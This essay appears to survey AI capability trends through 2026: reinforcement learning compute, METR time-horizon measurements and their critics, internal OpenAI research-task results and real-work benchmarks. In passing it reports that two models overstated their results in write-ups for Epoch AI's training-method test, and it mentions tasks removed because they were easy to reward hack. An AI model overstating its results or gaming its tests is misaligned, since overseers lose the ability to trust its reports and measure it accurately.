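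The forecast depended on how much computing power developers already used for reasoning training, which few had disclosed. Epoch AI relied partly on an estimate that R1's reinforcement learning had generated about 2 trillion tokens and cost about $1 million, or 20% as much as pretraining. That estimate was probably too high, because figures DeepSeek published later imply that R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts contained at most about 350 billion tokens. Reinforcement learning may therefore have had more room to grow than the forecast assumed.

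At least one company seems to have reached the limit quickly. In July 2025, xAI presented a chart suggesting that it had used as much computing on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pretraining. That November, Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close to this point but hadn't reached it. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article by the marketing agency Digital Applied, says that Cursor used more computing on reinforcement learning for Composer 1.5 than had gone into pretraining its base model. The largest developers rarely publish such figures, so it isn't clear whether or when OpenAI, Google and Anthropic passed this point.

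Overall progress hasn't slowed as the forecast suggested it might. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen in a straight line since September 2024. But this doesn't show that reinforcement learning kept improving models at the same rate, because developers have also improved pretraining.

OpenAI recently published figures on how well its pretrained models predict text. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from reasoning and other training after pretraining. Kourabi and Patel likewise wrote in January 2026 that major gains were coming from using more computing for reinforcement learning.

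Pretraining then started improving again with GPT-5.3, and GPT-6.2 predicts text far better than GPT-5.2 did. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says the company's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics after it moved to a better pretrained model. The text-prediction figures come from a small amount of test text, and Ord suspects that the way they were measured partly explains the shape of the trend, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

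If the trend is real, the gains of 2026 are still compatible with Ord's estimate, because they didn't come from reinforcement learning alone. They also suggest that better pretraining could save some of the computing and calendar time that long attempts take. A better pretrained model should succeed more often from the start, so a developer would waste fewer 11-day attempts on failures from which the model learns nothing.

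## How far models have got with tasks of hours, days and weeks

Progress should slow if training data gets scarcer as tasks get longer and nothing makes up for it. METR's measurements don't show a slowdown. Since 2024, the best models' 50% time horizon, measured in human working time, has grown from a few minutes to about a work week. But a program can check the results of most of METR's tasks. Models have also improved at real work and at tasks that take judgement, but they are much further behind on those.

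### From five minutes to a work week

These are METR's estimates for some of the leading models since 2024:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3 to 10 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
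| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | About 16 hours | – |

METR published the figures for the 2024 and 2025 models in January 2026, after enlarging its collection from 170 tasks to 228. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), and the one for Mythos Preview comes from the Faster, Please! article *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*.

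In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published the update that added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase per year.

The horizon has grown faster since METR began measuring it. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR's January figures give a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for models released since 2024.

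*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post from early 2026, put the growth in time horizons at about tenfold per year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing. In 2025, Epoch AI had warned of a similar slowdown. There was no sign of a slowdown by November 2026, when growth was still about tenfold per year, but the forecast also covers 2027.

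The newest figures are the least certain. METR can measure a model's horizon well only if its collection includes plenty of tasks that the model fails, and by February 2026 the best models succeeded at most of the tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the enlarged collection as nearly saturated. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours, which covers more than a year of progress at the current pace. According to Lee, METR's David Rein has stressed that the measurement is noisy.

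Timing people on long tasks is expensive too. In January, METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. It had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. Faisal reports that most of the human times in the November collection are also estimates. "About a work week" therefore means that a model succeeds about half the time on tasks that METR estimates would take a person that long.

A 50% success rate is also a low standard. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's horizon at an 80% success rate was only 27 minutes, about the same as older models'. This suggested that models were managing longer tasks without becoming more reliable. A few months later, however, Mythos Preview reached an 80% horizon of four hours, according to the author and investor Ramez Naam in *The Real World vs the Graphs*.

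### Whether the trend is real

METR's chart has many critics. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that it provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace workers. He objects to how METR timed people, to the use of tasks with public solutions, and to how unrealistic the tasks are.

The original human times came from a small group of engineers, whom METR recruited mainly through its staff's professional contacts. METR used 286 of their successful attempts at 97 of its tasks, about three per task. It paid them by the hour, which Witkin says gave them a reason to work slowly, but it also paid bonuses for speed. If a task took people four hours on average and the rate was $75 an hour, an extra hour of work would earn an engineer $75, but the fastest successful engineer would get a $300 bonus.

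If the people timed on the tasks were all too slow by the same factor, every horizon would be too long, but the growth rate would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend in several ways to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would lengthen or shorten the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Taking people's failed attempts into account would raise them by 28% to 47%.

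METR may have underestimated the growth rate if it gave its harder tasks to stronger engineers, because their times would understate how long those tasks take a typical engineer. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

Public solutions are a more serious problem, because a model may have seen them in pretraining. Witkin notes that about a third of the tasks in METR's main source collection had public solutions. If models had memorized some of these solutions, their measured horizons would be too long by an unknown amount. In its January update, METR dealt with some other flaws by removing 15 tasks and revising 53, mostly because the descriptions were confusing, the scoring was wrong or the tasks were easy to reward hack.

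That update also showed how much the estimates depend on the choice of tasks. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, while the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the added tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty.

### A stretch where longer tasks aren't harder

METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They estimated each task's difficulty from which models had solved it, then used the data to estimate how difficulty depended on human time instead of assuming the relationship.

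Difficulty rose fairly steadily with task length, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. When Nguyen and Fithian predicted results on tasks they had left out of the calculation, their curve did better than METR's type of curve on all 12 measures.

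They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but their finding changes how some of that growth should be interpreted. GPT-4o had a horizon of about 5 minutes in May 2024, and OpenAI's o1 had one of about 40 minutes that December. Most of that jump was across a range where longer tasks aren't much harder, so it exaggerates how much the models improved. Since then, horizons have been in a range where difficulty does rise with length, and they have kept doubling at least as fast as before. The growth of 2025 and 2026 is therefore better evidence against a slowdown than the growth of 2024.

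Nobody knows whether the pattern continues beyond 30 hours, the upper limit of the data Nguyen and Fithian analysed. They warn that difficulty could level off again for longer tasks or start to rise more steeply. If week-long tasks were barely harder for models than day-long ones, the latest horizons would make progress look larger than it was.

How long a task takes people also predicts a model's success much better in software than in other fields. Nguyen and Fithian mention that METR found little connection between task length and success for questions about videos, and that other researchers found a weak one across a broad range of office work. A single "time horizon for AI" for all kinds of work would therefore mean very little.

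### Clean tasks and messy ones

Witkin also complains that METR's tasks are unlike real jobs, and METR largely agrees. Kwa and colleagues listed the differences in their original paper. In METR's tasks, a program has to be able to score the result. The agent doesn't have to cooperate or compete with anyone, and it seldom has to ration a limited resource. A single mistake rarely ruins the whole attempt, and the environment changes only when the agent changes it.

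Kwa and colleagues scored their tasks for how "messy" they were in these and other ways. No model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half, and Witkin thinks METR should have made this its main result. But those were the models of early 2025, which had horizons of an hour or less. Kwa and colleagues also found no sign that progress was slower on the messier tasks, and the rate of progress is what matters for the argument about training. Even their messiest tasks were tidier than most jobs, though, because a program could score them.

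In November 2026, METR added tasks that no program can score. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. None of the designs was good enough for METR to use, according to Newsroom America. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

Designing an evaluation is an example of work with slow and unclear feedback. A design can look sensible but turn out months later to measure the wrong thing, or to have a loophole that models exploit. To train a model on this by trial and error, a developer would need thousands of designs and a way to tell which ones worked.

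Even so, models are getting better at it. METR rates Claude Opus 5.5's designs as "borderline above the bar", and a year earlier it rated models "clearly below the bar". METR can't calculate a doubling time from this because there are only a few judgement tasks and people have to score them. METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", and he expects trends in them to remain hard to establish.

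### Research tasks inside OpenAI

Companies can see how well agents do the work that employees actually give them. In November 2026, OpenAI published estimates for its own research staff:

| Time the task would take a person | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Two points per month are too few for a reliable estimate, but fitting METR's type of curve to them gives a rough one. If the typical tasks in the two groups took 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the agents' 50% horizon on this work was about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, doubling about every five months. That is slower than METR's doubling time of 3.6 months but still fast, and the agents improved at least as much on longer tasks as on shorter ones.

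The same calculation gives an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October, which is hardly any improvement. This extrapolates to tasks far shorter than those in the table, but Naam reaches a similar conclusion from OpenAI's fuller data. He estimates that the company's 80% horizon was about 16 minutes in October, after correcting for unclear requests and broken tools, and finds that it had grown only slowly since June. His estimate for Google is about 9 minutes.

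Naam compares these numbers with the task lengths METR's trend predicts from the models' scores on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. The predicted lengths are 33 times too long for OpenAI's models and 41 times too long for Google's. The original AI 2027 scenario, a forecast of very rapid progress that AI Futures Project published in 2025, overstates the length by a factor of more than 100. Naam concludes that the famous charts are badly misleading about what AI can do in real work.

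Much of the 33-fold gap could come from whose time METR and OpenAI use. METR times engineers who are new to a project, and in its own comparison they took 5 to 18 times as long as people who knew the project. OpenAI's estimates presumably refer to people who already know its systems. Correcting for this difference would shrink the gap to between twofold and sevenfold. Naam also mentions the difference, but he puts it at tenfold at most and notes that the gap is larger.

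The 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete. If 15% of the tasks employees assign are too vague or impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to succeed on 80% overall. On METR's original curve, this would cut the 80% horizon to a fifth of its true value and the 50% horizon to about two thirds. Naam tries to correct for such tasks and says his conclusions don't depend on how he does it. Still, the 50% figures are a better guide to how quickly the agents are improving.

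Neither correction explains why the gap has been growing. Faisal reports Naam's estimate that it has roughly tripled since June. The gap may be growing because employees hand over harder work as agents improve, which would hold the success rate down. OpenAI has warned that the mix of tasks may have changed, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

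The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 72% of the time at answering technical questions. They succeeded less often at launching training runs (35%), building training and evaluation environments (29%), and writing code for the systems that run finished models (25%).

The iXBT article reports that OpenAI's researchers gave humans most of the credit for the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, though some pretraining researchers said they had developed certain solutions with an agent. The researchers also thought they were still better than agents at choosing research directions and at judging code, data and scientific writing. One doubted that this advantage would last long.

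### Other tests of real work

Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its capabilities index. The test is useful because the tasks weren't designed for testing AI. But an all-or-nothing standard can hide progress, just as an all-or-nothing reward can in training.

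Agents have had similar results on research tasks. In "Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?", Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Engineering and research evidently depend on different skills.

Epoch AI's "Can AI automate AI R&D yet?" (October 2026) tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Neither had seen the human method, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but still didn't fully solve the task.

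METR's test of AI spending also involved inventing better ways to train a model. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than the person only below that budget.

METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers had cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR estimated that each further 1% cut took a person about 16 hours, or around $2,500, and two leading contributors said most of their time went into ideas that failed.

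Six models then tried to improve an already highly optimized version, with up to $10,000 each. A person would improve it by about 4% for that money. Opus 4.8 improved it by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain, and stronger models have come out since.

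Progress on freelance work has been much faster. The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents' work on real paid projects is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in "Remote Labor Index" (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

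### Why some kinds of work have improved faster

In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, though they expect AI to keep improving quickly. The rough figures above are consistent with both points. Between March and October, OpenAI's 50% horizon on its own research tasks, which are more open-ended, grew about 2.6-fold, while METR's doubling time implies nearly fourfold growth on mostly checkable tasks.

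Training data is one possible explanation, since developers can produce enormous numbers of graded attempts at tasks that a program can check, but far fewer at other tasks. The timing fits. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up when reasoning models arrived, and cautions that it may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to verify. But reasoning models also think for longer before they answer, so the timing alone can't show whether the training data or the longer thinking was responsible.

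In the speedrun and in Epoch AI's training-method test, agents could measure their own progress exactly and had thousands of dollars to spend, but they still achieved much less than people had. If longer thinking were the main cause, a large budget and clear feedback should have been enough for them to do well.

This could be because models have had little training on such tasks, since that training would be so expensive. One step with 512 attempts at $10,000 each would cost $5.1 million, and a run with as many steps as R1-Zero's would cost about $53 billion. If the data argument is right, progress on this kind of task should be slow, even though grading it is easy. But the results would look the same if the models' ideas weren't good enough, and more attempts wouldn't necessarily fix that.

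The Remote Labor Index is harder to reconcile with a strict version of the argument. People judge whether the work is good enough, yet the best score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year, so automatic grading of the final result can't be essential for progress. Better pretraining may have caused the rise, since it should help with every kind of work and OpenAI's pretrained models improved a great deal in 2026. Training on office work with rubrics is another possible cause. Developers changed both at once, so we can't separate their effects using the scores.

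How self-contained a task is may matter as much as how it is graded. A freelance client normally describes the job in writing and receives a finished product at the end, while an employee's task often depends on earlier conversations, the company's own systems and somebody noticing that the request doesn't make sense. This would explain why models do better on freelance projects than on Epoch AI's internal work, even though people judge both.

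It would also help explain OpenAI's results by type of work. The agents did worst on code for running finished models, even though this is fairly easy to check, because a program can measure whether the code is fast and gives the right output. They did best at monitoring training runs, which involves some judgement about what looks wrong. Ease of checking therefore isn't the only thing that matters, though the tasks may also have differed in length and difficulty.

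A company could test the packaging explanation by giving agents the same jobs in two forms, once as the employee originally asked for them and once with the background, files and success criteria written out. If agents succeeded much more often with the second form, they would mostly be missing context. If their success rate hardly changed, they would be missing skills, and better training data would be a more likely remedy.

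### Whether progress is getting more expensive

The argument predicts that each increase in task length will cost more than the last, so a steady doubling time doesn't fully refute it. Developers have been spending far more every year, and that growth could hide rising costs. No company publishes what it spends on training for each doubling of the time horizon.

METR examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. It concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the range of uncertainty as 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing wasn't the reason, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to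 the use of AI in Anthropic's own research.

Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. The index METR used consists of easily checked tasks, so it may exaggerate the improvement in other kinds of work.

METR also looked for anything that might hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. According to Infobae, METR found no evidence of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing or data. This is the most direct evidence so far on whether a leading company is running short of training data. But METR's view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment, and it isn't confident in the conclusion. Outsiders can't check the conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.
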